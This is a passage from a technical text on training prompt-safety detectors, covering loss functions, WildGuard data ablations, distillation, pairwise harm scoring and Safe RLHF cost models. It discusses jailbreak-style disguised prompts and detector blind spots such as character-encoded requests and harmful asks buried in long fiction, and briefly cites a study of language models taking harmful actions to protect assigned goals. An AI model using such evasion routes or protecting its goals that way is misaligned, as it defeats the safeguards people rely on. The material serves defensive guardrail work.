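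Suppose a training prompt asks which household chemicals would fill a closed room with gas fastest, and its label is "harmful". The head currently gives 0.2 for "harmful" and 0.8 for "safe", so the probability of "harmful" is exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + exp(0.8)) = 0.354. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, appeared earlier with soft labels. For a single correct label, it is the negative natural logarithm of that label's probability:

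L = −log p_correct = −log 0.354 = 1.04

The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The training procedure calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each raw value. For cross-entropy, the slope is the predicted probability minus the target, so it is 0.354 − 1 = −0.646 for "harmful" and +0.646 for "safe". The procedure therefore adjusts the model to raise the "harmful" value and lower the "safe" value. If one update moved each value by half the size of its slope, the values would become 0.52 and 0.48, the probability of "harmful" would rise to 0.51, and the loss would fall to 0.67. Real updates are usually much smaller and average over a batch of prompts.

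In the second design, the language model gives a probability to every word it could write next. Suppose it gives 0.30 to "unsafe", 0.60 to "safe" and 0.10 to all other words together. The loss is −log 0.30 = 1.20, and the update makes "unsafe" more likely at the expense of everything else. To get a score, the operator compares only the two labels:

score = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 0.33

This requires access to the probabilities. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the published software for the WildGuard detector doesn't provide them, so users get a verdict without a score.

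Encoders tend to be faster than language models. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) measured 26 milliseconds for its 0.3-billion-parameter encoder on a short text and 426 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. But ShieldGemma, a language model with 27 billion parameters, took 85 milliseconds because it writes a single word, while Qwen3Guard writes several. Much of the delay therefore comes from the length of the answer.

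Encoders can also be more accurate at small sizes. When Lee and colleagues trained several small models on the same data, an encoder with 435 million parameters had an average F1 of 73.6%, compared with 69.1% for a language model with 494 million. A language model's main advantage is being able to write out reasons as well.

### Making some errors count more

Plain cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between a missed harmful prompt and a false alarm. If the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the prompt asks for a nerve agent or for help with a novel. A developer who considers one error worse has to build that into the loss, for example with a *class weight* w on harmful prompts:

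L = −[w s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Here s is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the detector's score. Suppose 20% of a certain kind of prompt are harmful, and the detector can't tell which. Without a weight, the loss is lowest when it scores them all 0.20. With w = 4, the best score becomes

p = (4 × 0.20) / (4 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 0.50

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector now flags prompts with at least a one-in-five chance of being harmful. It catches more harmful prompts and blocks more harmless ones, without necessarily getting better at telling them apart. Its scores no longer estimate the probability of harm. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 after unweighted training would have much the same effect, so weights are most useful when mistakes matter more in some categories than in others, for example, more for biological weapons than for insults.

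*Focal loss* gives more weight to difficult examples by multiplying the loss by (1 − p_correct)^γ. With γ = 2, an example keeps 1% of its loss if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 49% if it gives 0.3. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses a variant to train LEG, a small encoder that also marks the words behind its verdict. This variant adds weight when a word's label matches its most common use in the training data. In the paper's example, "kill" can receive extra weight in a question about killing someone but not in one about killing a computer process, which is the kind of prompt where a detector is most likely to misjudge the word.

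LEG's results are mixed. After training on the Aegis 2.0 dataset, the 86-million-parameter version had an F1 of 67.6% on ToxicChat, compared with 57.1% for a plain classifier of the same size. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 55.3%, compared with 57.9% for the plain classifier.

### Changing only a small part of the model

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original parameters as they are and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

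W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,096, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. Training needs less memory, and a developer can keep one base model with a separate correction for each content policy. A low rank also limits how much training can change the detector's original behaviour, which may preserve useful abilities but can make a very different task harder to learn.

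A detector fine-tuned with LoRA can be strict or permissive, depending on how borderline examples are labelled. NVIDIA used LoRA to adapt Llama Guard into two versions of Aegis-Guard, with training data that included a "Needs Caution" class. The defensive version treats that class as harmful and the permissive version treats it as safe. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested both as filters for a chat model, using 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. With the defensive version, 12.4% of the harmful prompts succeeded and the system refused 16.0% of the harmless ones. With the permissive version, the figures were 32.7% and 3.6%.

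### WildGuard as a full example

WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter detector that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. Developers still use its training data, which contains 86,759 examples. Of these, 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with responses. About 87% of the examples are synthetic, 11% are prompts that people wrote for earlier datasets, and 2% are real user prompts.

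Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 narrow topics within 13 categories of harm so that it would write varied harmful prompts. GPT-4 also wrote harmless look-alikes, such as a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*. The team then rewrote both kinds in the style of real jailbreaks. The final set has 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless prompts in this style, so the style alone gives almost no information about the label.

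Models supplied most of the labels. GPT-4 labelled or checked much of the data, and OpenAI's moderation service labelled the real user prompts. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of prompt labels, 82% of response labels and 95% of refusal labels. The relabelling for AIMS, described earlier, also conflicted with many of the dataset's harder labels.

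The detector learns three tasks together. For each example, it writes whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. If there is no response, the correct answer to the last two is "N/A". Refusal needs its own label because a response can be harmless whether it answers a question or declines it. For instance, refusing to explain how to kill a Python process is unhelpful but not harmful.

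Training went through the data twice in batches of 128, or about 1,360 updates, and took around five hours on four GPUs. The team says that learning the tasks together improves the detector, but the paper's figures for prompts conflict. The jointly trained detector averaged 86.1% F1 on public prompt tests, while a detector trained on prompts alone averaged 86.0% in one table and 87.0% in another. The benefit is clearer for harmful responses, where the average on public tests rose from 76.4% to 82.4% with joint training.

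### What each part of the data added

The team retrained WildGuard several times, leaving out one source of data each time. The table shows F1 on prompts, in percent.

| Training data | ToxicChat | Aegis | HarmBench | WildGuard test, disguised prompts | WildGuard test, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8 | 89.4 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Without disguised prompts | 71.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
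| Without generated direct prompts | 75.3 | 90.6 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 89.8 |
| Without real user prompts | 60.5 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Without prompts from earlier datasets | 71.5 | 79.4 | 99.4 | 84.8 | 86.8 |

The 1,888 real user prompts had a large effect for their number. Removing them lowered F1 by more than 10 points on ToxicChat, which also consists of real chatbot prompts. Removing the disguised prompts lowered F1 by 8 points on WildGuard's disguised test prompts and by 12 points on HarmBench, which has no disguised prompts.

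The HarmBench prompts used in this evaluation are all harmful, so false alarms can't lower the score, and F1 can be converted directly into recall. Without the generated direct prompts in its training data, the detector missed about 34% of HarmBench, up from 2%. Copyright may explain some of the increase, because HarmBench includes copyright requests and most of WildGuard's generated training examples on that subject are direct prompts.

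Rao and colleagues conclude that every source is essential, but their results don't fully support this. Leaving out the direct prompts improved the scores on ToxicChat and on the team's own test. Leaving out the prompts from earlier datasets lowered the score on Aegis by 10 points, but a simple explanation is that 3,099 of those prompts came from Aegis's training set. The real user prompts and the prompts from earlier datasets helped most on tests that resemble them, so developers should include sources that resemble the prompts they expect in use.

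The choice of base model mattered much less than the choice of training data. Across six base models, the average F1 on public prompt tests ranged from 85.9% to 87.0%. By contrast, Islam and Surdeanu trained the same 86-million-parameter classifier on three datasets and tested each version on WildGuard's test prompts. It scored 87.2% after training on WildGuardMix, 75.0% after Aegis 2.0 and 65.1% after ToxicChat.

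As a filter in the chat test, WildGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the system refused only one of the 250 harmless prompts. Both versions of Aegis-Guard did much worse. However, the test prompts came from a dataset built with the same rewriting method as WildGuard's training data, so other kinds of attacks could be harder to detect.

### How GLiGuard reused the data

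GLiGuard, which Fastino Labs described in May 2026, was trained on the same examples. Its developers kept the existing safety and refusal labels and had GPT-4.1 add labels for 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. They describe the original labels as human-annotated, although models produced most of them.

GLiGuard's input lists the tasks and possible labels before the text, and one pass through the encoder gives a probability for every label. For tasks where only one label can apply, such as safe or unsafe, training uses the softmax loss described above. When several can apply, as with harm categories, each label has its own yes-or-no loss. The total loss is the sum over all tasks. Zaratiana and colleagues added a term to discourage the overconfident predictions they had seen in early experiments.

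GLiGuard had an average F1 of 87.7% on five prompt tests, compared with 88.0% for WildGuard, which is more than 20 times larger. Treating a prompt as unsafe if either the safety label or a harm category indicates harm raised GLiGuard's average from 87.0% to 87.7%. The gains came almost entirely from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which have no harmless prompts, while the score on OpenAI's moderation set fell by four points. Including tests with no harmless prompts in the average makes a stricter detector look better than it would be in ordinary use.

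The developers' examples show that the detector still depends too much on individual words. It flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories, even though its training data contained many disguised prompts.

### Learning to write reasons before the verdict

A developer can train a language model to write a rationale before its verdict. Since most datasets contain only labels, a stronger *teacher* model usually supplies the rationales. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 each example with its correct labels and had it explain why those labels applied. They checked 100 rationales by hand and found repetition, excessive length and references to the supplied labels. They then built automatic filters based on these findings and regenerated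 the rationales that failed.

The detector then learns to write the rationale and the verdict as one answer, with a cross-entropy loss on every token (a word or part of a word). A full rationale averages about 300 tokens, so most of the training goes into reproducing it. The teacher is given the label before it writes the rationale, so if a harmless prompt is labelled "harmful", it will probably write a plausible argument for the wrong verdict, and the detector will learn from it. The team acknowledges that it didn't thoroughly analyse whether the rationales were correct.

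All the detectors below started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and all the fine-tuned ones used WildGuard's data. The figures are average F1 scores in percent. The last column covers tests in which the rules in the input may differ from those used in training.

| Training | Prompts only | Prompts and responses | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.8 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
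| Labels only | 83.4 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full rationales, all examples | 84.6 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Full rationales, 5,000 examples | 85.2 | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Full rationales, 500 examples | 83.8 | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| One-sentence rationales | 84.2 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Half with rationales, verdict only in use | 84.9 | 84.7 | 85.5 |

Rationales added about one point under familiar rules. On prompts, the whole gain came from OpenAI's moderation set, where F1 rose from 72.4% to 79.3%, while the average over the other four sets fell slightly. Rationales helped more with unfamiliar rules, especially those that contradicted ordinary safety categories, such as a game's rule allowing slurs.

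The results also suggest that developers may not need many rationales. Liu and colleagues used 127,000 examples for GuardReasoner, whereas Sreedhar and colleagues found no further gain after 5,000 and concluded that reasoning detectors need less data than detectors trained on labels alone. But they didn't train a label-only detector on 5,000 examples, so the comparison is incomplete. The result for 500 examples also depended on 50 passes through them. With fewer passes, detectors trained on 500 examples averaged 74.6% on prompts and responses, less than the model scored before fine-tuning.

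Writing full rationales increased the average processing time by 170.7%, from 0.019 to about 0.051 seconds per example. One-sentence rationales increased it by 34.9%. The team also trained a detector on half the examples with rationales and half without, using a marker in the input to switch between the two (last row of the table). When this detector gave only verdicts, it added no delay and was at least as accurate under familiar rules as the detector that always wrote rationales. An operator could turn on rationales only for unfamiliar rules.

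*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) moves the reasoning into the model's internal calculations and reconstructs a written version only on request. It reports substantial speed gains.

### Distillation and inherited mistakes

*Distillation* trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. For HarmAug, Lee and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the teacher and a 435-million-parameter encoder as the student. Their loss combines the teacher's output with the dataset's label:

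L = (1 − λ) × (difference from the teacher) + λ × (cross-entropy with the label)

The difference from the teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. For a single prompt, the loss is lowest when the student's score equals

(1 − λ) × teacher's score + λ × label

The team set λ to 0.5 and got the best results when it rounded the teacher's score to 0 or 1. With these settings, if the teacher classifies a prompt as safe but the dataset labels it harmful, the student's best score is 0.5, so the label can partly correct the teacher.

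The student also trained on 100,000 harmful prompts generated by a small language model, paired with different responses or with none. The teacher labelled all of these examples, so both parts of the loss depended on its outputs, and there were no independent labels to correct its errors.

The table shows results on two sets of prompts. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Detector | OpenAI moderation, F1 | OpenAI moderation, AUPRC | ToxicChat, F1 | ToxicChat, AUPRC |
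|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80.6% | 0.887 | 48.6% | 0.482 |
| Student, original data | 70.9% | 0.787 | 61.2% | 0.684 |
| Student, with generated prompts | 72.4% | 0.879 | 62.8% | 0.755 |

The generated prompts helped the student rank prompts much better, but they raised F1 by less than two points. The student beat its teacher on ToxicChat even without them, probably because it also learned from WildGuard's labels. On OpenAI's set, the teacher remained ahead on both measures. The student's main advantage was that it cost about a quarter as much to run as the teacher and used 12% as much memory on WildGuard's test data.

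Neither the teacher nor the student could reliably detect harmful requests written as character codes, and both also had an AUPRC below 0.5 on them. The student may have inherited this weakness from the teacher, or it may never have been trained on such text. In either case, more examples labelled by the same teacher would be unlikely to fix it.

The team instead fine-tuned both models with LoRA, using a dataset of 25 encoded pairs with known labels. Each update also included ordinary examples to preserve what the models had already learned. After 200 updates, the student's AUPRC was above 0.9 on the encoded requests and still above 0.8 on WildGuard's test data. The teacher still performed poorly. The experiment used too few pairs to show whether the student would recognise other encodings.

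Every method in this section treats the supplied label as correct, and a wrong label can have a particularly strong effect. If a detector correctly gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.95 but the label is "safe", the loss is 3.0, compared with 0.05 for the correct label. Training therefore moves the detector strongly away from a correct judgement. Correct labels on similar prompts usually outweigh scattered errors, but not the systematic mistakes that a model annotator can make.

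Repeated testing can help find suspicious labels. Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained detector judge each training example four times, and it matched the label every time on 85% of them. They then gave extra training weight to examples the detector got right two or three times, which raised F1 by about half a point. Examples that a detector never gets right could be very difficult or mislabelled, so a developer should have people check them before training on them again.

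## Learning a harm score from human comparisons

A developer can build a harm score by showing people two prompts at a time, asking which is more harmful, and fitting scores to their choices. Unlike a label such as "harmful", the scores can show how prompts in the same class compare.

### Why comparing may be easier than grading

An annotator who rates harm from 0 to 100 has to decide what a 60 means and apply that standard for hours, and another may use only the top half of the scale. Annotators can say which of two prompts is worse without setting such a standard. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir et al., 2021) explains that comparisons also help with desensitisation. After several very offensive comments, an annotator may stop seeing a moderately offensive one as offensive, but can still tell which of two comments is worse.

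In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the general idea on seven tasks, none of them about harm. For each task, 100 people either gave every item a number or compared items in pairs. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Two tasks, taglines and search results, had no correct answer, so for those they counted disagreements between people instead.

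| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing items was faster than giving each one a number and had a lower error in all seven tasks, though part of the time saved was probably because people gave one answer for every two items. The advantage was small for rating taglines and search results, which is more like judging harm than estimating distances is. A comparison also provides less information than a number. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

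Collecting comparisons directly, rather than deriving them from scores, can change the resulting order. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) examines six crowdsourcing experiments and finds that the two kinds of comparison differed more when the task was more subjective.

Comparing every pair is impractical for large datasets, since 6,000 items form about 18 million pairs. For Ruddit, a dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments, Hada and colleagues showed annotators four comments at a time and asked for the most and least offensive. Those two choices give the order within five of the six possible pairs. Each comment appeared in eight groups, and six people judged each group. When the researchers randomly split the judgements into two halves and calculated scores from each, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88. *Best-Worst Scaling More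 Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found this method more reliable for scoring positive and negative sentiment than a rating scale with the same number of annotations.

### From choices to scores

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each item a score s and predicts a comparison from the difference between two scores:

P(a judged worse than b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

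Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows.

Take three prompts from earlier sections: which household chemicals would fill a closed room with gas fastest ("gas"), which household chemicals must not be mixed ("mixing"), and how to kill a Python process ("Python"). Suppose 88% of annotators judge the gas question worse than the mixing question, and 73% judge the mixing question worse than the Python question. Reversing the formula gives the gaps between the scores:

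s(gas) − s(mixing) = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

s(mixing) − s(Python) = log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

If the Python question has a score of 0, the mixing question 1 and the gas question 3, the model predicts that σ(3), or 95%, of annotators would judge the gas question worse than the Python question, although nobody has compared them. If the real figure were 75%, no three scores could fit all the results. Annotators might then be weighing several kinds of harm that don't fit on a single scale.

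With many prompts, the developer finds the scores by minimising a loss. For one comparison in which people judged a to be worse, the loss is

L = −log σ(s(a) − s(b))

If both prompts start with the same score, the loss is 0.69, and training raises s(a) and lowers s(b). To score new prompts, the developer trains a model to produce s from the text. This is how RLHF trains a reward model, except that a high score here means "worse" instead of "better".

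### Why comparisons can't set the line

Suppose a developer adds the same constant c to every score. For any two prompts, the difference becomes

(s(a) + c) − (s(b) + c) = s(a) − s(b)

The constant cancels, so it doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss on any set of comparisons. More comparisons therefore can't determine the constant. But it can change which prompts a detector flags. The table shows this for a detector that flags every prompt with a score above 0.

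| Added to every score | Gas | Mixing | Python | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Gas and mixing |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | Gas only |
| +1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | All three |
| −4 | −1 | −3 | −4 | None |

A different formula wouldn't solve this problem, because comparisons don't show whether a person wants to block or allow a prompt. Someone who wants to block all three prompts could give exactly the same answers about which is worse as someone who wants to allow them all.

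Researchers often remove the ambiguity by making the scores average zero. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does this for a scale fitted to 231 comparisons between harms, judged by language models. A negative score means only that a harm is milder than the average harm on the list. Ruddit's scores have a similar limit. A comment's score is the share of times annotators chose it as most offensive minus the share of times they chose it as least offensive. If every comment appears equally often, the scores average zero, however offensive the whole collection is.

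Comparisons also have to connect all the items. If annotators compare questions about chemicals only with each other, and insults only with other insults, the developer can add a different constant to each group's scores without changing the predictions for comparisons within either group. The scores then can't show whether the worst insult is more harmful than the mildest chemical question.

Labels that mark individual prompts as safe or harmful can be used to set the threshold between the two. If the content policy classifies the mixing question as safe and the gas question as harmful, the threshold must fall between their scores of 1 and 3. More labelled prompts with scores in that range would narrow it down. The developer can set the threshold this way after fitting the scores, or include the labels in training.

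### How Safe RLHF puts the line at zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used both comparisons and labels in training. To make a chat assistant more helpful without letting it give harmful answers, the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

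The cost model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score C. For a pair of responses, its loss is

L = −log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(t_w C_w) − log σ(t_l C_l)

Here C_w is the score of the response that people judged more harmful, and C_l is the score of the other. The labels t_w and t_l are +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the more harmful response's score above the other's. The second and third terms push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that scores 0, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An "unsafe" label means that a response is more harmful than this imaginary one, and a "safe" label means that it is less harmful.

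Suppose the more harmful response is unsafe and has a score of 0.5, while the other is safe and has a score of −0.5. The comparison term is 0.31 and each label term is 0.47, for a total loss of 1.26. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the comparison term at 0.31 and lowers the unsafe response's label term to 0.08. But the safe response now has a score of 1.5, which raises its label term to 1.70 and the total loss to 2.09. Because the loss now depends on the constant added to both scores, training can find the line between safe and unsafe responses.

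On test data from all three rounds of the project, the cost model identified the more harmful response 70.4% of the time and classified responses as safe or unsafe with 85.8% accuracy. When Dai and colleagues trained the assistant with a plain safety classifier's scores instead, its answers became harmless much more slowly. Comparisons therefore seem to help when a model has to learn from small differences between answers. A detector that only blocks or passes prompts may benefit less from them.

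Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, checked whether a cost score of zero matches the line people draw between safe and unsafe responses. They asked annotators to grade responses for safety, with grades of 3 or lower counting as unsafe, and compared the grades with the scores from a cost model of this kind. A score of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which is the boundary between unsafe and safe.

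### Can comparisons push a safe response over the line?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparison term can outweigh the labels. The term pushes up the score of one response in a pair even when both are safe. With k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels. They conclude that a safe response can score above zero just because the others are safer.

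This depends on how often each label counts. In the loss that Dai and colleagues give, every comparison comes with two label terms, one for each response. For the safe response with the highest score in its set, each comparison pushes the score up by 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability that it is the worse response. P is at least 0.5, so the push is at most 0.5. If the score is above zero, the accompanying label term pushes it down by more than 0.5. The net push is therefore downward, as long as people don't judge a safe response worse than an unsafe one. This is no longer guaranteed if a developer counts each label only once.

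In practice, the Safe RLHF cost model can flag many safe answers. Pandit and colleagues had an assistant trained with Safe RLHF answer 1,000 prompts, then had two models classify the answers as safe or unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94, and human experts agreed that 86 of those were safe. Pandit and colleagues' own model, trained only on labels, passed 786, and the experts agreed on 714. The cost model therefore flagged at least 628 safe answers. One apparent cause was its sensitivity to individual words. For example, it flagged an answer advising a novelist to "call a locksmith or wait".

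The two models also had different training data, so these results don't show that the comparisons caused the errors. Pandit and colleagues were testing their own method on prompts from their own test set. The older model's threshold of zero may not have suited the new answers, in which case a different threshold would have removed some of the false alarms.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and its moderation model

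PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that Ji and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 265,000 prompt-response pairs and 166,800 comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. It has 19 categories of harm and three severity levels for unsafe pairs.

The severity levels depend largely on how many people the harm affects and who has to deal with it. Minor harm needs only simple personal measures, moderate harm needs the authorities or professionals, and severe harm needs national or international resources. For drugs, the examples of the three levels are possessing a small amount, dealing on the street, and running an international trafficking network. Even the death of an individual counts as moderate, so an operator who blocked only severe harm could let through instructions for killing one person.

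GPT-4 suggested labels and explained them, and a team of 28 annotators made the final decisions. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of the labelled data, and a batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed. A human team and the researchers checked further samples. The annotators agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 86.2% of the time. GPT-4's suggestions may have made the labels more consistent, but annotators could also copy its mistakes.

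Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on the severity labels, not on the comparisons. It distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with an F1 of 93% and a false positive rate of 7.7%, compared with 87% and 10.7% for Llama Guard 2. The test used the team's own categories and labels, which favours their model. Identifying the level was harder:

| Severity level | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
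| Minor | 52% | 47% | 49% |
| Moderate | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| Severe | 71% | 64% | 67% |

The model assigned the severe level to only 64% of the severe pairs. If an operator blocked only that level, more than a third of the severe pairs would get through.

### Scoring prompts instead of responses

Both projects judge responses in the context of a prompt and count a refusal as safe even if the request was harmful, so their labels can't serve as prompt labels. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) found that only 12.8% of responses to prompts with a severity above zero were harmful. Those prompts accounted for 77.3% of the harmful responses, and the rest came from prompts with a severity of zero.

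The comparisons are even less useful for scoring prompts. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a model that reads only the prompt gives them the same score. The difference is always zero and the predicted probability always 50%, whichever response people chose. A developer who wants to score prompts needs people to compare different prompts.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives criteria for such comparisons. A prompt should count as more harmful if it targets more vulnerable people, asks for more graphic content or seeks more sensitive information, and as less harmful if the user explains that they want to avoid a risk. Two prompts that make the same request in different words should count as equally harmful. This requires a "tie" option, which the basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't have. The developer could count a tie as half a vote for each prompt.

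The developer also needs a safe or harmful label for each prompt, and enough safe prompts to set the boundary between the two classes. PKU-SafeRLHF would supply few safe prompts, because models wrote 77.6% of its prompts under instructions to produce harmful questions. With new labels and comparisons, the Safe RLHF loss can train a model to score prompts if s(a) and s(b) replace the two response scores. Annotators should also compare prompts from different categories, so that the scores share one scale. Dai and colleagues did not test this version.

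### The trap in chat preference data

The much larger preference datasets collected to train chat assistants often combine helpfulness and harmlessness in a single judgment, so a score learned from them may not measure harm alone. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other follows the instruction more fully. The refusal is less harmful but the other response is more helpful, so the annotator's choice depends on which quality they consider more important.

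Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference. Researchers who inspected samples of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and less than 80% of the overall ones.

Even when annotators compare two responses only on harm, their choice doesn't show whether either response is safe. In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, a user asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend deceptive emails and have the labels "unsafe" and "severe", but annotators judged the second less harmful. A developer who took "less harmful" to mean "safe" would teach the detector to allow the second response.

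If a developer labels one response in every pair safe and the other harmful, each pair with two safe or two unsafe responses produces one wrong label. If 60% of the pairs are like this, at least 30% of all the labels will be wrong. The prompts are still useful once people have labelled them, as Meta's red team did for Llama Guard.

### Checking a severity scale with comparisons

Comparisons can also test a scale that came from another source. *SafeAtlas-VL* (August 2026) has five levels, based mostly on how far three judge models agreed that a request or response was unsafe. To test whether people would put the items in the same order, three annotators each judged 500 pairs, choosing the riskier item or a tie. The table shows the results for the 1,000 judgements on pairs whose items came from different levels.

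| Distance between levels | Same order as the scale | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| All | 71.0% | 18.2% | 10.8% |

The paper emphasises that 89.2% of the judgements did not reverse the scale's order, but this figure includes ties as successes. In the other 500 judgements, which compared items from the same level, annotators judged the risk to be the same 67.6% of the time.

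A second check, with five annotators and 600 pairs, tested the detector's 0-to-100 scores. The annotators chose the same item as the detector in 34.4% of pairs with scores less than 5 points apart, and in 96.6% of pairs with scores at least 50 points apart. A small difference, such as 62 versus 65, is therefore not a reliable sign that one item is more harmful. All the items involve images, so agreement on text prompts may differ.

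These comparisons support the order of the levels, but the results would be the same if every item moved up one level, so the researchers also asked people to assign levels to another 600 items. The original labels matched the most common human answer for 52.5% of items and were within one level of it for 83.8%. The detector did better than the labels it had learned from, matching the most common answer for 59.8% of items and coming within one level for 91.7%. An error of one level can still change the outcome for an item next to the operator's cutoff.

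## Training with preference pairs and rewards

After supervised fine-tuning, a developer can train a detector further on its own answers, either by marking one answer as better than another or by giving each answer a score called a *reward*. Neither method helps much if the detector only answers "safe" or "harmful".

### What a reward adds when the answer is one word

Suppose a detector gives the right label for a prompt with probability p. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the detector samples a label from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Training raises the average reward, which for this prompt is p. Supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy raises log p instead.

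Let z be the right label's logit minus the wrong label's, so that the probability of the right label is p = σ(z). As z increases, the average reward rises at a rate of p(1 − p), and log p rises at a rate of 1 − p.

| Probability of the right label, p | Push from the reward, p(1 − p) | Push from cross-entropy, 1 − p | Chance that 16 answers all get the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 85% |
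| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 85% |

When the detector assigns the correct label a probability of p = 0.01, it is confidently wrong and needs a large correction, but the gradient from the reward is only a hundredth as large as the gradient from cross-entropy. The reward can reinforce the correct label only when the detector produces it, which here is about once in a hundred answers, whereas a labelled example provides it every time.

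The last column matters for *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which learns from differences in reward between several answers to the same prompt. At p = 0.01, there is an 85% chance that all 16 answers are wrong, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the label reward. At p = 0.99, all 16 are usually right and GRPO again learns nothing from this reward, but there is little left to learn.

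Rewards for correct labels also make the detector's score less useful. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of prompt are harmful and the detector can't tell which. Cross-entropy is lowest when it gives them all a score of 0.70. If the detector answers "harmful" with probability h, the average reward is

0.7h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.4h

This is highest at h = 1, so the reward pushes the score towards certainty. An operator who later wants to move the threshold would find fewer scores in the middle of the range.

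If a detector writes only a label, rewarding correct answers mostly teaches it what it would learn faster by training directly on the labels. Rewards can help mainly when the detector writes other text before the label, or when some errors are worse than others.

### Reasoning and unequal costs

Suppose a detector classifies the question "Which household chemicals must not be mixed?" under a content policy that allows safety information, so the correct answer is "safe". The detector first writes a sentence about what the user wants. In 30% of its answers, it writes that the user wants to avoid a dangerous mixture, and it then answers "safe" 95% of the time. In the other 70%, it writes that the user wants to make a toxic gas, and it then answers "safe" only 20% of the time. Overall, it is right in 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 20% = 42.5% of its answers.

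If training made the detector produce the harmless reading 90% of the time instead of 30%, it would be right 87.5% of the time, even if it labelled each reading as before. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the better reading only if a person or a teacher model writes it down. Training with a reward requires only the correct label, because it reinforces whatever reading led to that label.

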